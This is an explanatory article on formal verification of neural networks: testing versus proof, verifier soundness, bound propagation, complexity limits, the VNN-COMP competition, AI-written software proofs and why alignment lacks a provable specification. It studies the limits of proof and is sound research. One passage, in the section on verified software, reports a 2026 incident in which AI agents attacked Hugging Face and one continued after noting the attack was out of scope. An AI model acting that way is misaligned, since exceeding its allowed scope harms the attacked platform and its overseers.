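# Formal safety proofs for AI systems and the limits of complete causal models of neural networks

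## What it means to prove that an AI system is safe

A formal safety proof for an AI system shows, by deduction from a mathematical description of the system, that it never violates a stated safety property. Such proofs belong to formal verification, a branch of computer science that researchers have applied to ordinary programs for decades and, more recently, to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. Nobody has proved that a large trained model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the objectives people intended for it. Whether anybody could depends partly on mathematics and partly on how well people can understand the inside of such a model.

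### Testing and proof

A sorting routine takes a list and puts it in order. If a programmer tests one on a thousand lists and they all come out in order, the programmer knows only that it worked on those lists. A proof follows the routine's steps and shows that the output must be in order for any list. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, uses sorting to distinguish evidence from necessity, and asks which of the two could ever support a claim of alignment. The distinction is much older than the worry about AI. Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, granted that testing is good at revealing bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

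A bug in TimSort, Java's standard sorting routine, shows how much testing can miss. Python and Android also used TimSort, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that relied on it well into the billions. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to prove the Java version correct, which failed because of the bug. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and records the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge. Its design requires each run on the record to be longer than the next two put together. Suppose the record reads 120, 80, 25, 20, 30. The routine merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks only the last three entries, which meet the requirement, and stops, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45. The programmers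 had reserved space for the record on the assumption that the requirement always held. As a result, an array of 67,108,864 elements can need 41 places when the program has only 40, and the program then crashes. After an earlier bug report, the maintainers had enlarged the space for smaller arrays and listed the problem as fixed.

De Gouw and his colleagues repaired the routine and gave a computer-checked proof that the repaired version always finishes without such a crash. They did not prove that its output is sorted. A proof covers only the property that was specified.

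Testing amounts to proof when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues against Dijkstra's slogan. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. If a checker can only feed in texts and observe the outputs, and must never approve a faulty model, then in the worst case it has to try a number of texts proportional to that total. A proof about a language model therefore has to use something besides its observed behaviour, either a special structure in the set of inputs or the internal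 structure of the network.

### The form of a safety claim

The safety claims that researchers try to prove about a system mostly share one form:

*for every input x in domain D, the pair (x, f(x)) satisfies φ.*

Here f is the function that the system computes, so f(x) is its output on input x. The domain D is the set of inputs that the claim covers. The specification φ (phi) is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and it is either true or false of any given input and output. Agarwal defines alignment verification in these terms, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the verification of neural networks in general in nearly the same terms.

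One much-studied network steers an aircraft away from others. It scores every possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft carries out the one with the lowest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents the rule that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying much more slowly, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. The "if" part defines D, and the "must" part is φ. A single input in D that violates φ, called a counterexample, refutes the claim.

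A proof of such a claim needs a mathematical description of the system, a specification and a domain, and a valid proof can have little value if any of these is wrong. The description of a network normally treats its numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a guarantee for the exact network need not hold for the rounded one. The specification may leave out something that everybody took for granted. For example, a routine that throws a list away and returns an empty one satisfies the specification "the output is in order", so a specification of sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof checker, a program that inspects every inference in a proof, will not detect such an omission, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns.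 The proof also applies only within the domain D, so the aircraft rule gives no assurance about two aircraft a mile apart.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and reports whether the system meets it. Researchers judge verifiers on two qualities:

- A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that violates the specification.
- A verifier is *complete* if it certifies every system that does meet the specification.

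Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that rejects every system is sound, and one that approves every system is complete. Testing can also be used as a verifier, by searching for counterexamples and certifying the system if none are found. Szász and colleagues observe that this procedure is complete, since a system that meets the specification has no counterexamples. It is not sound, because the search may miss a counterexample. For safety, unsoundness is the worse defect, because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one may hold back a good system.

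Authors use "complete" in slightly different ways. Many verifiers can also return "unknown", and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a verifier complete only if it never does. Both senses describe verifiers and are unrelated to whether an explanation of a network covers all of the network's parts.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function put together from many small operations. Each unit of the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, usually with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve called an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

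ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The units are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are *hidden units*. A unit's *activation* is the number it produces on a given input. The bend in the ReLU function allows a large enough network to approximate any continuous function. Without a bend or curve of some kind, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training automatically adjusts the weights, over and over, until the network does well on a set of examples.

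A network with two hidden units is enough to illustrate most of the ideas that follow. Its inputs x1 and x2 are numbers between 0 and 1, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

On the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the first hidden unit produces 0.7, the second produces 0, and the output y is 0.7. Swapping the inputs swaps the hidden activations and leaves y at 0.7. In general, y = |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1 for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1. In the form given above, D is the set of all such pairs, and φ is the condition y ≤ 1. Because D contains infinitely many pairs, testing individual pairs cannot prove the property, even for a network this small. The slightly stricter property y ≤ 0.9 is false, since the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1 and are therefore a counterexample.

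The property y ≤ 1 is a *semantic property*, meaning that it depends only on which outputs the network gives for which inputs, not on how the network is built. Swapping the numbering of hidden units h1 and h2 does not change the function the network computes, so the property still holds. Having two hidden units is not a semantic property, because a network with four could compute the same distances. It is harder to say whether alignment is semantic. Agarwal requires it to be, but also assumes that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in how aligned they are, which is impossible if alignment is semantic. The inconsistency reflects uncertainty about whether people who want an aligned model want a guarantee about its behaviour or about its internal goals.

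A neural network is unusually easy to inspect in one respect, because anyone who has its weights can trace each multiplication that led to an output. But the weights don't come with an explanation of what each unit does. A person can work one out for the two-unit network, where the first hidden unit measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and the second measures how far x2 exceeds x1. A large model has billions of weights, and training set them to values that together reduced the error on the examples, without anyone assigning a function to any unit.

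Proofs about ordinary programs usually work piece by piece. In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by establishing a fact about each instruction and then combining those facts, and Albarghouthi notes that program proofs still follow this pattern. The pattern is easy to apply when a programmer can state what each piece is for. *Vehicle* (2024), which introduces a language for verifying programs that contain neural networks, reports that this approach suits networks badly because their parts have no readable meaning and do not combine in a meaningful way. The number of parts is a further difficulty. Dijkstra advised programmers to let a program and its proof "grow hand in hand", but the search for a proof about a trained network starts after the network is finished. On one influential view, that search must start by recovering the missing explanation of what the parts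 do, in the form of a causal model of the whole network.

### Correct software, narrow rules and alignment

People who call an AI system "verified" may mean any of three things, and a proof of one is no proof of the others.

People who say an AI system has been proven safe may mean that the software running the model is correct, for example that it multiplies the right numbers and never writes to the wrong part of memory. This is ordinary program verification, which treats the weights only as data, so the same proof would hold if someone swapped in the weights of a model that gives dangerous advice. Proofs of this kind are getting easier to write. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. A model can now propose a long proof for a separate checker to accept or reject. The model's mistakes may waste time,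 but a working checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

They may instead mean that the model's outputs obey a narrow rule, such as y ≤ 1 or the rule about distant aircraft. As Albarghouthi argues, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks for these tasks. Researchers therefore write rules for the parts of good behaviour that they can define. Some of these rules are easy to prove for a model of any size. A language model typically ends in a step called softmax, which turns its final scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are positive and none is larger than the sum, so every result lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. This proof applies to even the largest models, but it doesn't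 help with safety because it would hold whatever the weights were.

Rules that do bear on safety depend on the weights and are much harder to prove. They also tend to need more than one proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of property: those of the network, which handles only lists of numbers; those of the task the numbers represent; and those of the whole program that calls the network. For the aircraft, these would be a bound on some scores, a rule about feet and angles, and the claim that the complete controller keeps two aircraft apart over a whole flight. Each step from one to the next requires a further argument.

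The remaining claim, that the model is aligned, is the only one of the three with no proof of any kind for a large trained model. Proving the other two would not prove alignment, because correct software can run a model that obeys many narrow rules and still does harm that none of them covers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may have solutions under restricted conditions, but argues that such solutions do not establish any general guarantee.

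Researchers have not agreed on a φ for alignment to put into the formula, and without one they can't use even the usual alternative to proof. Engineers certify medical devices and aircraft controls by measuring how far they deviate from a defined target and accepting them if the error is small enough. As Agarwal points out, that method needs a target too, so "this model is 99% aligned" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what the percentage measures.

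## What can be proved about neural networks today, and at what cost

Researchers prove narrow rules about a network using programs that search for the proof automatically. Faster methods give looser results. The two-unit network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, illustrates this. The property to prove is again y ≤ 1 for inputs between 0 and 1.

### Interval bounds and case splitting

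The cheapest method pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns the negative part of that range into zero, which leaves h1 between 0 and 1. The same reasoning puts h2 between 0 and 1, and adding the two ranges gives

0 ≤ y ≤ 2.

This is a valid proof that y never exceeds 2, but it does not prove the property. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1 on the same input. They are never both positive, because one requires x1 to exceed x2 and the other requires x2 to exceed x1. Interval bounds give the range of each unit but not how the units depend on each other, so a verifier that relies on them is sound but not complete. It is also very fast, requiring little more computation than running the network twice. In a deep network, however, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the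 layer before, so the final range is often too wide to prove anything useful.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost connection. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0. If x1 < x2, the same argument works with x1 and x2 swapped. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds.

The method extends to any ReLU network. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its number along unchanged, or off, producing zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and linear programming, a standard technique, quickly finds the largest value of that sum. A verifier that works through every combination of states is both sound and complete, but a network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n combinations. The small network has four combinations,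 only two of which matter. Each network in the aircraft collision-avoidance system has 300 hidden units, which allows about 10^90 combinations.

Many of those combinations never occur, especially when a network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between on and off along a straight line across the square of possible inputs. So 300 units divide the square into at most 45,151 pieces, and a verifier needs to check only one case per piece. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, the same geometry puts no practical limit on the number of cases.

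### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading tools compute tighter bounds than intervals and split into cases only where those bounds fail. Their basic technique, linear bound propagation, encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the curve lies on or below the line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

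In the two-unit network, let z stand for x1 − x2, so that l = −1 and u = 1. The formula gives h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 for the first unit and h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds these bounds, the z terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. This improves on intervals because each bound is an expression in the inputs, so the verifier can use the fact that one unit's bound falls as the other's rises.

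For any α from 0 to 1, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z), so any of these lines can serve as a lower bound. Choosing α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second gives y ≥ z, which guarantees only that y ≥ −1. Choosing α = 1/2 for both gives y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. Every choice gives a true bound, so a program can adjust the lines freely without risking a false proof. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the procedure that trains networks. It won the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

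Straight lines do not always suffice. Suppose the network has a second output, m = (x1 + x2 + y)/2, which equals the larger of the two inputs, and the property to prove is m ≤ 1. Interval bounds give m ≤ 2. Linear bounds use y ≤ 1 and give m ≤ 1.5, which is better but still too weak. A tool then turns to branch and bound:

1. It computes a bound for the whole domain and stops if that bound proves the property.
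2. Otherwise it picks a unit that could be on or off, or the range of one input, and splits the domain there.
3. It bounds each part separately, sets aside the parts where the property now holds, and splits the others again.
4. It finishes when no parts remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when its time runs out.

For m, one split is enough. Where x1 ≥ x2, the output y equals x1 − x2, so m equals x1, which is at most 1. In the other part, m equals x2. On larger networks, splitting can hugely reduce the number of cases to check, because a bound that proves the property in one part of the domain covers every combination of the remaining units' states there. If the bounds are loose, though, the tool may have to keep splitting until it approaches the full 2^n cases.

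Much of the competition between tools is over how to avoid those splits. α,β-CROWN adds each split to its linear bounds as an extra constraint. Its developers told the organisers that a new technique, which discards parts of the domain that cannot contain a violation, can cut the running time by more than half on some control problems. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a method from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a set of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, the tool records the reason and avoids repeating the same contradiction.

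### How hard verification is in the worst case

Verifying a property of a ReLU network means determining whether any input violates it. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. "Complete" means that every other question in NP translates into this one. A fast method for finding counterexamples would therefore also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

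A logic puzzle can be translated into a network as follows. Let a, b and c be statements with the value 1 if true and 0 if false, and consider the condition "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can include one such unit for each condition in the puzzle and add up their outputs. Because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the network adds a term for each statement, such as a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The total is never negative, and it can reach zero only if some assignment of true and false meets every condition. The property "the total is always above zero" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Puzzles of this kind were the first problems shown to be NP-complete.

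The result also limits how short proofs can be. A counterexample is short, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few researchers expect, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly. Even a cleverer prover, human or artificial, could not find a short proof of those properties.

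Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose a further difficulty because their inputs can be texts of any length. Their attention heads let the computation at one word use information from other words. A head in a working language model blends information from many positions, but theorists often study a simpler kind with *unique hard attention*, where each head takes its information from the single position with the highest score. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports that Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying even simple properties of these simpler transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves a specific theorem of this kind, that deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can describe a set of texts that other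 standard notations need far more space to describe.

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and the EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve them, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture. Models closer to real ones are not known to be easier to verify. Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2025 that verifying transformers with fixed-precision numbers is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, another class whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method. With softmax attention and no limit on precision, verification becomes undecidable, so no program can answer correctly in every case.

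These theorems depend on the domain D as well as the architecture. A deployed language model accepts texts only up to some maximum length. If the safety claim covers only those texts, a counterexample is a text of limited length that anyone can check by running the model, so the question is again in NP, though still far from easy to answer.

Both completeness results describe the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every network and property, though for ReLU networks this rests on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast method. They don't establish how hard it is to verify any particular trained network. Checking a system against a specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, is PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet chip designers do it routinely because real designs rarely resemble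 the worst case. Nobody knows whether large trained networks are also easier to verify than the worst case, and the best available evidence comes from running the verification tools.

### What the verification tools attempt

Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025, which had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits in one set can total at most six hours, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. The tools ran on rented cloud machines, the most popular of which had one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

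The networks range from a few hundred parameters, meaning weights and added constants, to more than a hundred million:

| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | helps aircraft avoid collisions | about 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
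| cifar100 | classifies small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TLL Verify Bench | computes a two-level lattice function | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 | classifies photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The networks in this table were proposed as challenges, and tools have not necessarily proved every property of them. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest TLL network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

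Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The domain D contains one chosen image and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and φ requires the label to stay the same. A proof for one photograph of a dog therefore covers only that photograph and its near copies. Other problem sets use broader rules. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. The properties to be proved include monotonicity and limits on the estimate when the sensor readings fall in given ranges. In a set from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos, the task is to determine whether a network that plans the flow of electricity violates physical and operating limits by more than a stated tolerance.

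Transformers appear only in small, simplified versions. The two in the ViT set have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The models label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, far below what unrestricted networks achieve on the same images. The property covers changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel, one step on the usual brightness scale, and a tool has 100 seconds per image. The team left out images on which a standard attack found a counterexample or a simple verifier already succeeded, so the set tests tools only on harder cases.

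None of the competition's problems involves a language model that answers questions. Its sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters and reads thousands of tokens. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have so far done little work on verifying transformers.

A tool's report that a property holds may be wrong without the competition organisers noticing. When a tool reports a violation, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They require no comparable certificate when a tool reports that a property holds, and they usually do not know the right answer themselves. A tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses 150 points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The organisers try to reduce the risk of undetected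 errors with problem sets designed to test the verifiers.

### Proofs about physical systems

A network that controls a vehicle is safe only if the vehicle stays safe over time, and a bound on the network's output does not prove that. Each action changes the vehicle's position, which becomes part of the network's next input, and this loop may run for hours. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), handles the loop by dividing the proof between control theory and network verification.

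A car approaching an obstacle at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop if it can brake at a rate b. An engineer can prove that the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives, as long as its controller brakes whenever waiting until the next decision would leave less than the stopping distance. This braking rule defines a *control envelope*, a set of actions that are safe in each situation, and the proof covers any controller that stays within it, including a neural network. VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a specification φ for the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier then proves that the network satisfies φ, and the two proofs together establish that the whole system is safe for unlimited time.

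The formula for stopping distance contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and his co-authors therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which breaks a condition with squares and products into many linear ones while remaining sound and complete. They applied the method to networks that output climb or descend instructions to help an aircraft avoid another aircraft. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they found the networks unsafe and mapped the regions of counterexamples.

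Such a proof holds only for the equations of motion it assumes, and some closed-loop proofs approximate even those. In the quadrotor problems of VNN-COMP, the verifier checks a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the system moves, which keeps the system inside a safe region. The aircraft's true equations are hard for the tools to handle, so the α,β-CROWN team replaced them with a small network trained to imitate them. A successful proof therefore guarantees stability only for the controller combined with that network. Another problem set has a camera-guided aircraft moving at a steady speed along a taxiway. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels count as views of a taxiway, so researchers added a network that generates the camera image from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for other variation in the scene. These four inputs replace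 thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only the views that the generator can produce.

### Cheaper proofs for the software around a model

Meanwhile, proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods firm Theorem described how Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a way past the main historical obstacle, the years of expert work that such proofs required.

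The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or running them on automatically generated inputs. A fuzz test identifies an entry point, where outside data comes into the library, and so suggests what to prove. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, Claude converted existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points. The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. A separate program called Rocq checked each proof against its specification. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports a total of 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. That is too much for people to review, but a reliable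 checker makes reviewing the proofs by hand unnecessary.

Failed proofs exposed bugs, as the attempt on TimSort had done. РБК-Украина reports hundreds of bugs, including some that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. Others included a counter that could fall below zero and make a decompression routine write outside its allocated memory, and a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions.

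Each proof guarantees only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The programs are single-threaded and include all their library code in one file. A decoder that never crashes but always returns the wrong picture could pass. Anthropic acknowledges that verified software is not free of errors. The company was reporting on its own product, so its claim about cost deserves independent confirmation. The correctness of the proofs depends much less on the company's word because Rocq checked them, but Rocq cannot check whether Claude turned a fuzz test into the right specification.

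Similar work has started on the programs that run language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, funded by the British research agency ARIA. Its premise, in the words of ARIA's call for proposals, is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The team aims to prove that fast serving software computes the function defined by a model's weights. Among other shortcuts, this software stores its working memory in scattered blocks, reuses calculations when two texts begin alike, and interleaves requests from many users. A mistake in one of these shortcuts could put part of one user's text into another user's answer, and a proof would rule out such mistakes.

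If Keystone succeeds, its theorem will have the form

*for every text x, served(x) = f(x),*

where f is the function defined by the weights. The theorem places no condition on f, so it would hold for a dangerous model too.

Verified software can still limit the damage that a badly behaved model does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification partly because AI agents might attack the systems they run on. It argues that verification can secure a large share of the vulnerable components, though not remove every risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing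 the same. A proof about the attacked software might have blocked one route of attack, if its specification covered the flaw involved, but it would not have changed how the agents responded to obstacles.

The methods that made software proofs easier to produce are hard to apply to a neural network's weights. In ordinary code, a language model can often reconstruct the programmer's reason for writing a loop and turn it into the next step of a proof. There are no such reasons to reconstruct from trained weights, so a verifier computes bounds and checks cases instead. An AI system may search for proofs faster than a person, but it can produce a short proof only if the network has structure that allows one.

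## Why alignment has no specification that a proof could use

Every proof described so far begins with a rule that somebody managed to write down, such as a bound on a score, a braking distance or a guarantee that a program exits normally. Nobody has written such a rule for alignment. The argument that nobody can do so at present has four premises:

1. A proof needs a precise specification φ.
2. Whether a system is aligned depends on its effects on people and the world, or on its reasons for acting, and not only on the form of its outputs.
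3. A specification about effects needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and this model must stay accurate wherever the system acts.
4. No such world model exists.

If all four are true, nobody can yet state the alignment of a general-purpose system in a form that a proof could use. Specifying the system's reasons instead of its effects would remove the need for a world model, but it would require a reliable account of what happens inside the network.

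### Precise rules and correct rules

A rule about harm can be precise without being correct. For example, a developer could train a second network, J, to score answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and specify that J(x, f(x)) must stay below 0.1 for every question x. This rule is as precise as y ≤ 1, because J is a definite function with known weights. But a proof of the rule would rule out harmful answers only if J scores every harmful answer at 0.1 or above.

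*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that a proxy for harm can match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. A model trained until J accepts all its answers may have learned to write harmful answers that J accepts. Learning the rule from people's choices has a different weakness, because even unlimited data can fit several sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or fear lifts, and if she broke a leg, she would need different help in each case.

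The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything people might want in every context. The rule about J resembles level 4, where a logical formula relies on neural networks to define words like "harm". Such a formula is precise enough for a verifier, but its correctness depends on networks that nobody has verified.

A guarantee weaker than proof still requires φ, as does the claim that a model is "99% aligned". The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a model fails instead of proving that it never does. In June 2026, one of its researchers listed "something to align to" among the plan's ingredients, meaning a well-defined mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. This function has to exist, though it could be slow and impractical.

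### From outputs to outcomes

Some useful rules concern only the form of an output. For example, a developer can require that a model never print a certain password, and checking this takes no knowledge of the world. But whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about the person who receives it. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be sound advice for one adult and dangerous for another who takes a second medicine. If both type the same question and get this answer, the input-output pair (x, f(x)) is the same, so no specification φ that depends only on that pair can tell the two cases apart.

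A specification of harmless advice therefore has to include what happens next. If M is a world model that gives the outcome of each output, the claim to prove becomes

*for every input x in domain D, the outcome M(x, f(x)) satisfies φ.*

Nobody can predict outcomes with certainty, so a realistic version limits a probability:

*for every input x in domain D, P(harm | x, f(x)) ≤ ε.*

Here P is the probability according to M, and ε is the risk people have decided to accept. A proof of this claim is only as reliable as M. It also needs a definition of harm in M's terms, but people disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

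Judging a system by its effects raises the question of how far into the future to count them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a hypothetical AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. By the standards of the time, its action might have been perfectly aligned. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, a definition based on eventual consequences would retrospectively classify the system as misaligned. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known when it took place.

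That approach requires less of the world model, which would have to match only the best knowledge available at the time, but it also weakens the guarantee. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later emerges. A system could give that help and still pass the test of foreseeable harm.

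### The parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is the fullest attempt to supply a specification that a proof could use. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose this framework, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that the system, or each output it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model.

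For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would describe the conditions the car drives in, including roads, weather and other drivers. Monitors would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system with simpler rules would take over if they did not. The main world model would then need to be accurate only when the car relies on it, which is easier than being accurate everywhere, but the backup system would still need assumptions of its own.

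World models also have levels. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already build adequate models by hand for systems in known or controlled settings, such as aircraft controllers. They doubt that anyone could do this for a system that deals directly with the world economy or with human users.

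A world model can also be safe without being accurate, if all its errors are on the side of caution. For human behaviour, one proposal is to list the things a person might do and require the system to be safe whichever of them happens. This works well for traffic, where a verifier can allow for anything a driver could do within the limits of the car's engine and brakes, but badly for advice, because a reader might do almost anything with an answer. If the model allowed for every possible reader, the only safe output would be silence. Großmann cites a related result by Mattsson and colleagues, who showed in a game-theoretic model that if an AI cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second.

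The remaining option is to include the model's error rate in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. Estimating ε is also hard, because there is little evidence about unfamiliar situations, where errors are most likely.

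### Provably safe systems and narrow guarantees

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They expect the inner workings of language models to be too messy to verify. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI tools then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware runs the code only after checking its proof. People control the specification, and AI helps them make it complete. As with Claude's software proofs, people can rely on a separate checker, and one existing checker has only 300 lines of code.

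"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, the paper argues that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This reasoning holds for a formally stated property of a finite machine, but the proof that must exist could consist of checking every state one by one, which no computer could finish. The theorem also cannot be applied to "this system is safe for humanity" until somebody has expressed that sentence in axioms.

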